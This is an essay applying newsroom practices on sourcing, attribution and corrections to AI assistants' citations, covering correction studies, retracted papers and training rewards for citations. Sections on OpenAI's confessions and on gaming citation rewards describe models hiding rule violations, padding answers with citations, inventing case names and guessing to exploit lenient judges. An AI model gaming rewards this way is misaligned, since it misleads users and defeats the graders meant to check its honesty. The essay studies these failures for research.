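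Choosing a different source may be better than adding a warning. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so an assistant evidently can do without them. But an assistant that avoids such sites can start citing them as publishers adapt. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports on *Washington Post* tests involving the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site that one man runs to influence chatbots' answers. Copilot cited it in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude initially relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A developer that tests its sources only once before an election could easily miss such a change.

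### Several outlets with one origin

Newsrooms ask for a second source because two people who learned something separately are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper is three times as likely to print it if it is true. One report raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%, and a second independent report raises it to 90%. If the second newspaper copied the first, the probability stays at 75%, however many other newspapers also copy it.

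In the Harnwick example, an assistant could cite the *Courier*, the *Post* and the city's website for the 31 percent figure and appear to have three sources. If the *Post* copied the *Courier*, and both the *Courier* and the city relied on the police, then the police are the only source. Citation recall and precision would still be perfect, because all three pages contain the figure.

Real answers have the same problem. When asked about bird flu, Gemini gave 20 sources, but most of those cited for its list of symptoms were different pages from the same American health agency. In an answer about Greenland, it cited a shared Gemini conversation, which was its own earlier output. The security firm VisionHeight had identified the Kalamazoo Beacon as one of 37 connected websites. An assistant that compared several of them might conclude that local newspapers across the country agree.

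Software can detect some shared origins by looking for long runs of identical words, a news agency in the byline, common ownership, or two pages that credit the same press release. Sources can lack all of these signs and still share an origin. For example, two reporters may have called the same police spokesperson and written up the answer in different words. Newsrooms usually solve this by asking the other reporter's source directly, which an assistant can't do.

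The test should therefore count the separate origins of the cited pages, as far as anyone can trace them, rather than the number of links. For a routine fact such as a concert date, one good source is enough. For an accusation of a crime, an answer with only one origin should state that nobody else has confirmed it. Graders would still have to decide which claims are serious enough to need confirmation, so this part of the test needs a person or a list of topics fixed in advance.

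### Accurate attribution of a false claim

An answer can name its source, quote it exactly and still mislead. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued that newspaper reporters use quotation marks and opposing viewpoints partly to protect themselves from criticism and libel suits. A reporter who can't confirm a senator's claim about missiles before the deadline can still accurately write that the senator made it, which spreads the claim even if the claim is false.

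Courts only partly accept attribution as a defense against libel. In American and English law, someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they attribute it accurately. The main exceptions protect fair reports of official proceedings, such as trials and parliamentary debates. The same reasoning applies to honesty. A writer who has good reason to doubt a claim but repeats it without comment is using the attribution to avoid responsibility.

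In one of the EBU's examples, Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs "equivalent to those applied by its trading partners." The broadcaster's reviewer objected that this was the White House's claim, which several economists had refuted. If Copilot had added "according to the White House," it would have met the rules on naming the source and separating fact from opinion, but readers still would not have learned that the claim was probably wrong.

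Chatbots can also make a false claim more believable by repeating it. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video. The article argues that chatbots can give such campaigns more credibility than any social media post could. This is plausible, given how many people trust AI answers to factual questions, but one episode can't show how large the effect is.

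The pass condition should also require an answer that relays a disputed claim to give the strongest evidence against it in the same passage, or to state that the assistant found no confirmation. Testers can grade this automatically with claims they already know to be false, as NPR and NewsGuard did with state propaganda. For new claims, nobody yet knows the right answer. An assistant that refused to repeat any unconfirmed claim would pass the test but be useless for following the news, because accusations often matter before anyone can prove them.

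### Work that needs a person

Many newsroom rules assume that someone can gather new information. A reporter who doubts the 31 percent can call Ana Roth and ask whether it covers the whole city, or find an officer who will share the full figures in confidence. An assistant has to rely mostly on what others have published. An agent with an email account could write to the police, but a reply might take days, and the user wants an answer now.

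This doesn't excuse an assistant from the rule. It can state that the *Courier* got the figure from the police and that the assistant found no other count. That is less useful than a phone call, but it accurately describes what the assistant did, and a grader can check it against the search record.

Confidential sources require more care. Vincent and colleagues point out that an anonymous source is anonymous only to the public, since the reporter, and often the editor, knows who it is. One of their stories, in the *New York Times*, attributed an account of a video call at OpenAI to "three people who were on the call." Readers can give this some weight because the newspaper vouches for those people. An assistant that shortens the attribution to "sources say" omits both the description of the sources and the name of the newspaper that vouches for them. To pass the test, the assistant must keep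 both, which software can check by comparing the answer with the article. The assistant cannot assess the three people, so it should never present their account as its own finding.

Sometimes the right decision is to leave a name out. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked ChatGPT about the charges in a criminal trial, ChatGPT named a young victim whom Norwegian outlets generally did not name. A test that gives points for naming people would have rewarded this answer. In news organizations, editors make such decisions, often based on the country's press code and the details of the case.

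Above all, the rules assume that someone is responsible for the text. The Radio Television Digital News Association, an American professional body, asks in its guidance for broadcasters, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Journalism*, whether journalists can review all AI-influenced content before it reaches the public and, if they can't, whether newsrooms can justify using it. An assistant that writes answers for millions of people would fail the first test, because no staff could review every answer.

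Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The business site Disrupts says an AI assistant drafted *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* from an announcement, and its editorial director then fact-checked, edited and approved it. This disclosure is better than most, and it names someone readers can contact with complaints. The headline still makes the result sound like a general failure, although Full Fact called the result mixed and found many reliable answers.

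Naming the person responsible for a story gives that person a reason to be careful. In the Ars Technica case, the reporter lost his job and the editor had to apologize. A model has no job or reputation to lose, but the company behind it has a reputation, so some newsroom rules work better as tests of the company. A grader could check whether the product states who is responsible for its answers, whether readers can reach that person, and whether anyone reviewed a sample of answers before release. A company could pass all three checks with a dishonest model, and having an honest model wouldn't make up for failing them.

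## Corrections after publication and after an AI answer

A newspaper can still be honest about an error after publishing it. Suppose the *Courier* itself had printed that bicycle thefts fell by 31 percent across Harnwick, and a reader wrote in to say that the figure covered only the station. An editor would check with the police, correct the article, add a visible notice and enter the change in the newspaper's list of corrections.

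*Correcting the record*, Scolman's article for the Center for Journalism Ethics, collects advice from people who study corrections or help newsrooms with them. Deborah Dwyer, a consultant, separates corrections, for what was wrong at publication, from updates, for what has changed since. Dwyer also wants newsrooms to make it clear how to contact the newsroom, because otherwise mainly well-connected people get errors fixed. Joy Mayer, who runs Trusting News, thinks a policy that a newsroom doesn't follow is worse than no policy.

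### How rarely newspapers correct their errors

In 2007, Maier presented a study of how often newspapers correct their errors. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 local stories from ten American newspapers and asked a main source in each story about factual errors. About 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, just under 2%, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2%.

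The study took the sources' word for what was wrong, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or title, so the 2% is not the correction rate for serious errors. It is more damaging that 130 sources said they had told the newspaper about the error, and their complaints led to four corrections. Editors may have checked some of the other 126 complaints and found the source mistaken, but that probably doesn't explain all of them.

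Writers have misreported these numbers. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports that 98% of 1,220 errors went uncorrected, but 1,220 is the number of stories. In a chapter for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the communication scholar Mike Ananny gives a correction rate of 11%, from Maier's earlier study of 22 newspapers. But Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that about one in ten sources in that study told the newspaper about the errors they found. The 11% may therefore be the share of sources who reported errors, not the share of stories that newspapers corrected.

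Maier blames incentives for much of the failure. Some sources thought complaining would be futile or feared reprisal, and reporters could ignore a correction request with few consequences. Punishing errors may not help, because it can discourage people from admitting them. Kirstie Hettinga, who studied how journalists experience error, told Scolman that penalties for frequent mistakes can create a "culture of cover-up or nondisclosure."

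The number of published corrections is a poor measure of how many errors a newsroom makes. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004. Slate attributes the rise to the newspaper actively asking for complaints, not to worse reporting. When NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports.

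### What a correction does to trust

Newsrooms often justify corrections as a way to build trust. The European Journalism Observatory refers to studies in which American readers appreciated corrections and saw them as a way to regain credibility. But what people say they value and how they react to a particular correction can differ.

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, tested how 2,862 Americans recruited online reacted to corrections. All participants saw a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then saw a second feed with a retraction by the CBC, a critic's post questioning the story, both, or neither.

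| Second feed | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Both scales have four points, and the changes are relative to people who saw neither message. The retraction cut the share who still believed the story from 63.3% to 19.0%. The loss of trust equaled about one reader in nine moving down one step. Part of the retraction's advantage over the critic may come from the wording, since the CBC admitted its reporting fell short while the critic mostly asked questions.

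The experiment measured trust within the same survey, so it can't show how years of reliable corrections affect a reputation. But it does make it hard to argue that corrections raise trust immediately. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found a similar drop in trust in two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Fact checks made beliefs more accurate, but people who saw political ones trusted the news less.

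Less trust isn't necessarily bad. Someone who learns that a broadcaster published a false story has a reason to trust the broadcaster slightly less. The same applies to assistants, which most people who ask them factual questions already trust. But an AI company that admits errors may lose users to one that stays silent, so it has the same reason as a newspaper to say nothing.

### What breaks when the text is an AI answer

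An assistant's answer lacks most of what the newsroom process depends on.

| Step | At a newspaper | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the error | Many people read the same article, often including those it describes | Usually only the user sees the answer, and a person it misquotes may never find out |
| Someone checks the report | An editor asks the reporter and looks at the notes | The company can read the conversation and search record if it kept them, but the same question may now get a different answer |
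| The text changes | The editor changes one article | There is no shared text to change, and the model writes a new answer for the next user |
| Readers see a notice | The notice stays on the article | The user may have acted on the answer and never reopen the conversation |
| A record remains | The newspaper lists the correction | Any list would describe answers that nobody else saw |

Telling readers about a correction could be easier for an AI company than for a newspaper. A newspaper rarely knows who read a faulty article, but an AI company often knows which account received a faulty answer and could message that user. The message wouldn't reach people who were not signed in, or anyone the user shared the answer with.

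Dwyer's distinction between corrections and updates also applies differently to AI answers. Journalists judge an article by what was true at publication, while readers expect it to be true when they read it. An assistant writes its answer as the user reads it, so the age of the text doesn't excuse an error such as giving last year's theft figures as current.

An assistant can still admit an error to the user, avoid it in later answers, and respect corrections made by its sources, but doing one of these doesn't imply doing the others. A model could apologize for the citywide 31 percent and give the next user the same figure, because a conversation does not ordinarily change the model's parameters.

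### Admitting an error after answering

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to admit their faults. After answering, the model receives a system message (an instruction from the developer or the software, not the user) to write a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

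During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by reporting that it broke a rule. Hettinga's remark about penalties suggests a similar remedy for newsrooms.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

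OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, including hallucination. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. Read literally, that is a share of all answers, not of violations, so it is hard to interpret without the rate of violations in each test. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of answers, it hid or missed 22% of its violations.

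A second, more informative result came when OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's main answers got worse, according to a stronger grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the weak grader scored those too. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. That is plausible for an experiment with limited computation, but it may not hold for a more capable model or after much longer training.

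According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A confession might therefore reveal that an agent cited the *Courier* without opening the article, but not that it misread the station's figure. Confessions are thus weak at finding errors but may be useful for measuring honesty. Testers could compare a confession about sources with the record of pages the agent received. OpenAI does not report such a test on citations in its summary.

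The user also doesn't see a confession unless the product displays it. A hidden confession doesn't correct the answer for the user, just as a correction kept in a newsroom's internal file doesn't correct the article for readers.

### Whether the next answer is right

Full Fact tested the second ability in a trial it reported in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. The charity counted 39 major errors in the first five months.

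Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. Many entries cover several models. In one, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Five of the six later entries repeat earlier errors, and the sixth is a new error by Grok. Before the fact check appeared, Grok had falsely quoted New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as saying that the UK had "lost its moral compass." Afterward, it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

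When Full Fact asked every question again, at least one model repeated the original error in only 5 of 33 cases. That is encouraging, but some of the improvement could have happened without Full Fact's articles, because answers vary from day to day and other outlets may have debunked the same claims. Comparing these results with those for false claims on which Full Fact delayed its article would help separate these effects. The best evidence that the articles mattered is that several corrected answers cited them.

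OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a programmers' interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the models were out of date, and said that its own website consistently debunked the claims when it tried them. But Google ran its tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the tests can't show how the website would have answered before then.

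In the trial, assistants found corrections that someone else had written. The improvement depends on the search returning the fact check and the model using it, and the error may come back if either step fails. It also depends on someone having checked the claim, which is unlikely for a mistake in one person's private answer.

### Retracted and corrected sources

A retracted study or an overturned court decision is not valid support for a claim, even if its text matches the claim word for word. Scientific papers are the best test of whether assistants take account of corrections to their sources, because journals publish formal retractions and databases collect them.

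Models without search rarely recognize retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B described 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when the models were right, the detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong. The instruction to answer from the title and abstract may have lowered the scores, because the models often replied that the text did not mention a retraction.

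The same models made only 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers about the full text of other articles. Chatbots did much worse in a test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of publications that included 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and misclassified almost 18% of Boldt's intact ones. Thelwall left out the authors' names, so the results may differ partly because models judge a paper by its author's reputation.

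Asking a model directly about retraction is also an easier test than ordinary use, where most users don't ask. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that ChatGPT treated claims from retracted articles as true, partly true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time, and called them false in 1% of cases.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells. The study was always a retracted one, so a model was right to name it but wrong to do so without a warning. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 of 93 answers and gave no warning in 27 or 28 of them, depending on which of the paper's counts is right. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers, according to the main table, and gave no warning in 37. DeepSeek used only one, but it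 invented references in 82 answers, so its low rate of citing retracted papers is not a sign of better attribution.

Search alone does not solve the problem. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues gave nine free tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not do so for any. When the tools wrote topic overviews, they included the retracted paper without a warning in 13 to 53% of cases. Most of the ranking could be chance, since there were only 15 papers, and the grading was strict, counting "heavily criticized" as wrong, but these limitations less easily explain the failure of all three research tools.

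Much of the problem of AI tools citing retracted papers seems fixable with better data. An MIT Technology Review article, copied in the AI Incident Database, reports a test in which Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, and the tool cited five in a repeat test. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay points out that a user may still upload a PDF saved before the journal retracted the paper, and that copy contains no retraction notice.

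Newspaper corrections are even harder to track, because no equally complete database of them exists. Some news sites remove faulty stories without explanation, a practice that Nieman Reports calls scrubbing. If the *Courier* silently changed "Harnwick" to "the station," an assistant using a saved copy of the old page would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Whether the omission is dishonest depends on whether the notice was in the model's input. Thelwall's comparison set happened to include three articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and eight of the nine full-text answers about them reported the retraction. The ninth, from DeepSeek, stated that the title and abstract did not indicate a retraction. Nine answers are too few for an estimate, but it would be simple to run a larger test that gives a model pages with correction notices and counts how often its answers omit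 them.

### Who is able to fix an error

Ananny's chapter describes press freedom as including a newsroom's capacity to find its mistakes, understand their causes and change the practices behind them, without depending on outsiders. A newspaper that writes with generative AI gives up some of that capacity. It can correct the article, but another company owns the training data and the model, so the newspaper can't find out why the error occurred or prevent the next one.

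If newspapers corrected few of their errors, AI companies have trained models on many uncorrected ones. Ananny concedes in the Knight First Amendment Institute chapter that a model is unlikely to reproduce any single mistake, because it learns from many sources and developers try to reduce errors. The concern about uncorrected errors is strongest for local stories, where one newspaper's article may be the only source.

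The argument's weak point is that an organization able to correct its errors may not do so. The newspapers in Maier's study had full control of their own pages but corrected only about 2% of the stories that sources called wrong. Ananny acknowledges that the press may not use its power to correct, and even counts the power to ignore a mistake as part of the press's autonomy. For assistants, the argument therefore supports giving outsiders access to the causes of errors more than it supports leaving correction to whoever controls the system.

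The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already lets individuals demand that a company correct inaccurate personal data about them. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but not correct it. Blocking is a poor substitute because it can also remove true statements. The law covers only personal data, so it would help Ana Roth with a false statement about her but not the *Courier* with a misread theft figure.

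### A public error log

A company could publish a list of its assistant's errors, much as newspapers publish corrections. An entry for the Harnwick answer might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, reworded | Did guarded parking reduce bicycle theft in Harnwick? |
| False statement | Thefts across the city fell by 31 percent |
| Correction and source | They fell by 31 percent at the station and 4 percent across the city (*Harnwick Courier*) |
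| Type of failure | Unsupported citation |
| Version | Model name, date, search turned on |
| Cause | The article was in the model's input, and the model misread it |
| Reported by | The newspaper |
| Repeat tests | Wrong in 12 of 20 answers before the fix and 1 of 20 after |

This contains more than newsroom experts recommend. One of them told Scolman that a good correction doesn't repeat the false information, and Hettinga advises leaving out where the error came from because readers don't care. But researchers and other developers would care, and the cause is the field that bears on honesty, because it would distinguish a misread page from one the assistant never opened.

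An AI company could not log every faulty answer separately because there would be too many. If its assistant gave 100 million answers with citations a day and 1% had a serious problem, that would be a million faulty answers a day. Even if users reported only one in ten, as Maier's sources did, the company would receive 100,000 reports a day. It would have to group them by claim and log only the errors that recur when it repeats the question. If an error occurs in 10% of answers, repeating the question 20 times would give an 88% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). For one-off errors, the company could publish a rate estimated from a random sample of answers.

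Privacy limits what the log can include. A question may reveal the user's illness, though rewording it usually solves this problem. A false accusation against a private person does more harm if the company reprints it, so the log has to leave the person out, and some of the most harmful errors would be counted but not described. An outside auditor with access to the full entries could check that the company was not using privacy as an excuse to hide errors.

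Complaints can also be strategic. A campaign might report every unfavorable answer as an error, and a publisher might demand links to its own site. The log could accept only complaints that identify a specific statement and a source that contradicts it. It is hard to manipulate whether a page exists or contains a quotation, but complaints about emphasis or bias would need a separate process. Publishing rejected complaints, at least those from organizations, with the reasons for rejection would make organized pressure easier to see.

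The company most open about its errors would have the longest list of corrections, so regulators and reviewers should not treat the number of entries as a score. They could instead submit errors they have already confirmed and measure how many the company logs, how long it takes and how often the errors return. In Maier's study, newspapers published corrections in response to 3% of such complaints.

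## Training and designing systems to cite honestly

An error log helps only after an assistant has given a false citation. To prevent false citations, a developer can train the model to cite more accurately or build software that makes some errors impossible.

### Rewards for good citations

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) traces citation rewards to two early systems. OpenAI based WebGPT's reward on people's preferences between answers with citations. DeepMind based GopherCite's reward on a separate model's judgment of whether each quoted passage supported the claim. GopherCite's approach rewards support directly, and the newer methods below follow it.

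Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5, and then went through reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. For each question it wrote eight answers, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. The main reward came from a checklist for each question, which another model wrote and kept revising as the answers changed. A smaller reward covered citations:

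> citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved passage

A model judge rates how well the cited passages support the claim, either fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether they are relevant to it (1 or 0). The claim score is the harmonic mean of these two ratings, so a relevant passage that does not support the claim scores 0.

On 100 science questions, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 77.4% on precision and 43.1% on recall, but it may have lost points because the testers had to download the pages it cited, whereas DR Tulu supplied the passages itself. The test used a different judge from the one used in training, so DR Tulu's gains probably didn't come only from learning the training judge's weaknesses.

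It is less clear that the citation reward caused the improvement, because Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 training steps. In a separate experiment, they continued training for another 650 steps from that point, with and without the reward. The overall scores on the science questions were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a large effect would probably have been visible. The reward may still have mattered in the first 650 steps, which both versions shared.

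In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on 2,234 puzzles with one correct answer each. One puzzle might be to name the police chief of a town where guarded parking opened at the station and bicycle thefts fell by 31 percent. Before training, a model splits each puzzle into separate statements, in this case about the parking, the thefts and the police chief. A statement passes if the agent's final answer names the people and places in it, the cited pages fully support it, and other supported statements connect it to the answer. The judge has access only to the page content that the agent received.

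> reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × share of statements that pass

"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the share is relative to the best attempt in the group. A wrong answer scores zero, however good its citations are.

With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter agent answered 24.8% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, when it had more room to read than in training. An agent rewarded only for correct answers managed 18.9%, and the same model before reinforcement learning 20.5%. Zhang and colleagues also compared citations on questions that all three agents had solved:

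| Training | Pages cited | Statements that pass (of 10.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Reward for correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that rewarding only correct answers leads an agent to document its work less. This is consistent with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that such rewards did not measurably improve faithful citation. Even the best agent documented only about half of the statements behind its correct answers.

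Citation rewards also seem to work on documents with images. *MCite-RL* (2026) reports higher citation precision on all three of its test sets, and more accurate answers in most settings.

### How a model can game these rewards

The crudest way to train a model to cite sources is to reward it for the number of citations it gives. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

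The citations probably did not cause most of that fall, because the share of answers ending with the required yes-or-no line dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, which may have cut the line off. In the audit of case names, which is more relevant to citations, software found 12 names in a sample of the trained model's answers. All 12 passed a check of their form, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk therefore propose counting only citations that a case-law database confirms. This would remove the reward for invented cases but not for padding an answer with real, irrelevant ones. The preference model in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also favored quantity. Zhang and colleagues limit padding by having their software read at most 20 cited links per answer.

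A reward for support has a different weakness, because trivial claims are the easiest to support. DR Tulu's formula gives full marks to a sentence that has no citation and needs none. The eight-sentence Harnwick answer used earlier to explain recall and precision would earn about 0.83. If the model added eight sentences such as "Many cities worry about bicycle theft," the reward would rise to 0.91, even with the faulty citations unchanged. DR Tulu's checklist reduces this problem, since filler does not help an answer cover what it should.

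Zhang and colleagues fix the statements in advance so the agent can't choose easy ones. When they removed the requirement that statements connect to the answer, their agents learned to name people and places that fit a single statement but had nothing to do with the answer. The smaller agent's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Fixing the statements in advance also requires puzzles with a known structure, which most users' questions don't have.

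Another shortcut is to paste in retrieved text, since the source will almost always support it. Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of what their evolving checklist can penalize.

All of these rewards also depend on the judge. Leung and colleagues tested eight model judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report, after deliberately altering many of the claims. One altered claim was that a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a finite sum. The cited source, a calculus textbook, defines the series as an infinite sum. The source is relevant but contradicts the claim, so a reward that gives separate credit for relevance would reward a false statement. The instructions for the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* have a related flaw, because they define full support as support for "most information in the statement." The Harnwick sentence with the wrong citywide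 figure could therefore count as fully supported.

The judges rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. These rates probably overstate how well the judges notice alterations. Only 18.4% of the pairs had a source that supported the claim, although about 40% of the claims were unaltered. Many sources therefore would not have supported even the original claim, so a judge could reject the pair without noticing the change.

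The judges more often erred by rejecting good citations, which they did 18 to 47% of the time. Leung and colleagues warn that such a judge could train a model to hedge or cite too little. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was too lenient, so developers can't assume that all judges err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues checked their own judge by hand on 164 statements and found it right on 95.1% of them.

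### When citing nothing should pay

Zhang and colleagues' reward gives zero both for a wrong answer and for an admission that the agent doesn't know, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models have this flaw. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares such tests to an exam in which a blank answer scores zero but a wild guess might be right. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

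The remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. Applied to citations, a supported one could earn 1, a false one could cost 3, and no citation could earn 0. If the model's confidence that a citation is sound is *p*, then:

> expected reward = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

| Confidence | Expected reward without a penalty | Expected reward with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
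| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If wrong citations carry no penalty, a model can expect a better score from guessing than from citing nothing. A penalty can make citing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*. If a correct citation earns 1 point and no citation earns 0, the penalty has to be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 1 for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues' paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty sets the threshold at 67%. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* correctly gives 3.

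The penalty also gives a search agent a reason to check its sources. If the agent is 70% sure of a link, citing it has an expected reward of −0.2. If it opens the page and becomes 95% sure, the expected reward is 0.8.

This arithmetic assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 18% of good citations, about the lowest rate in Leung and colleagues' test. A citation the model is certain about then earns 0.28 on average (0.82 − 3 × 0.18) instead of 1. If the judge never accepts a bad citation, the threshold rises from 75% to about 91%. At a rejection rate of 25%, even a correct citation earns nothing on average, and the best strategy is never to cite. A developer who raises the penalty to discourage false citations therefore needs a judge that rarely rejects good ones.

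If an assistant gets a reward of 0 for stating the 31 percent figure without a source, it can avoid every penalty by dropping its links and keeping its claims. The reward should treat an unsourced statement as neutral only if the assistant says that it has no source for the claim. Otherwise, training could replace false citations with false statements that give the reader no source to check.

A model must also have a usable sense of its own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were only about 0.6 points. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model's behavior changed in the right direction, but it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

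Training may help models follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier methods taught models to abstain at one fixed level of risk, and that an attempt to teach them to follow a threshold in the prompt failed. The paper presents RLEC, a method that trains models to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. These experiments are about whether to answer a question, so using the thresholds for individual citations is still a proposal.

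### Software that makes some errors impossible

In the simplest of these designs, software copies quotations so that the model doesn't retype them. Anthropic's Citations API, released in January 2025, does this for documents that a programmer supplies, though the model can still misinterpret the passage it quotes.

Some research systems select passages before they write anything. Hirsch and colleagues found that the extracts copied by one such system, AI-Q, rarely had errors, but that 62.0% of the sentences in which its searcher summarized several documents at once did. The comparison favors copying, because an extract could fail only by losing necessary context, while a summary could fail in four ways. In another system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the sentences that summarized a single document had errors, so combining documents seems to cause more errors than rewording them.

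A third design accepts only links to pages that the system has retrieved. DR Tulu instructs its model to cite only passage identifiers that its tools returned, and the second part of its citation reward reinforces this. A developer could go further and have software delete any other identifier. This would be stricter than checking whether a link works, because a working link may lead to a page the system never retrieved.

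Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested such a design with small models that a newsroom could run on its own computer, which matters for leaked or confidential documents. They used a laptop with 24 GB of memory, and a typical run took two to three hours. The system first summarizes the collection and plans five to seven lines of search, then writes a separate report on each. It drops reports that a judge finds irrelevant or incomplete and merges the rest into a final brief. Every passage has a key computed from its text, and each claim includes the key of its source passage.

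One collection contained 64 articles and reports on AI and the environment, and the other contained 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland. The researchers checked every claim in the separate reports. For the hallucination score, they counted 1 point for a minor invention, 2 for a major one and 3 for a critical one, and averaged the totals per report.

| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Invalid citations | Hallucination score |
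|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 0% | 1.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 10% | 8.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 0% | 22.50 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |

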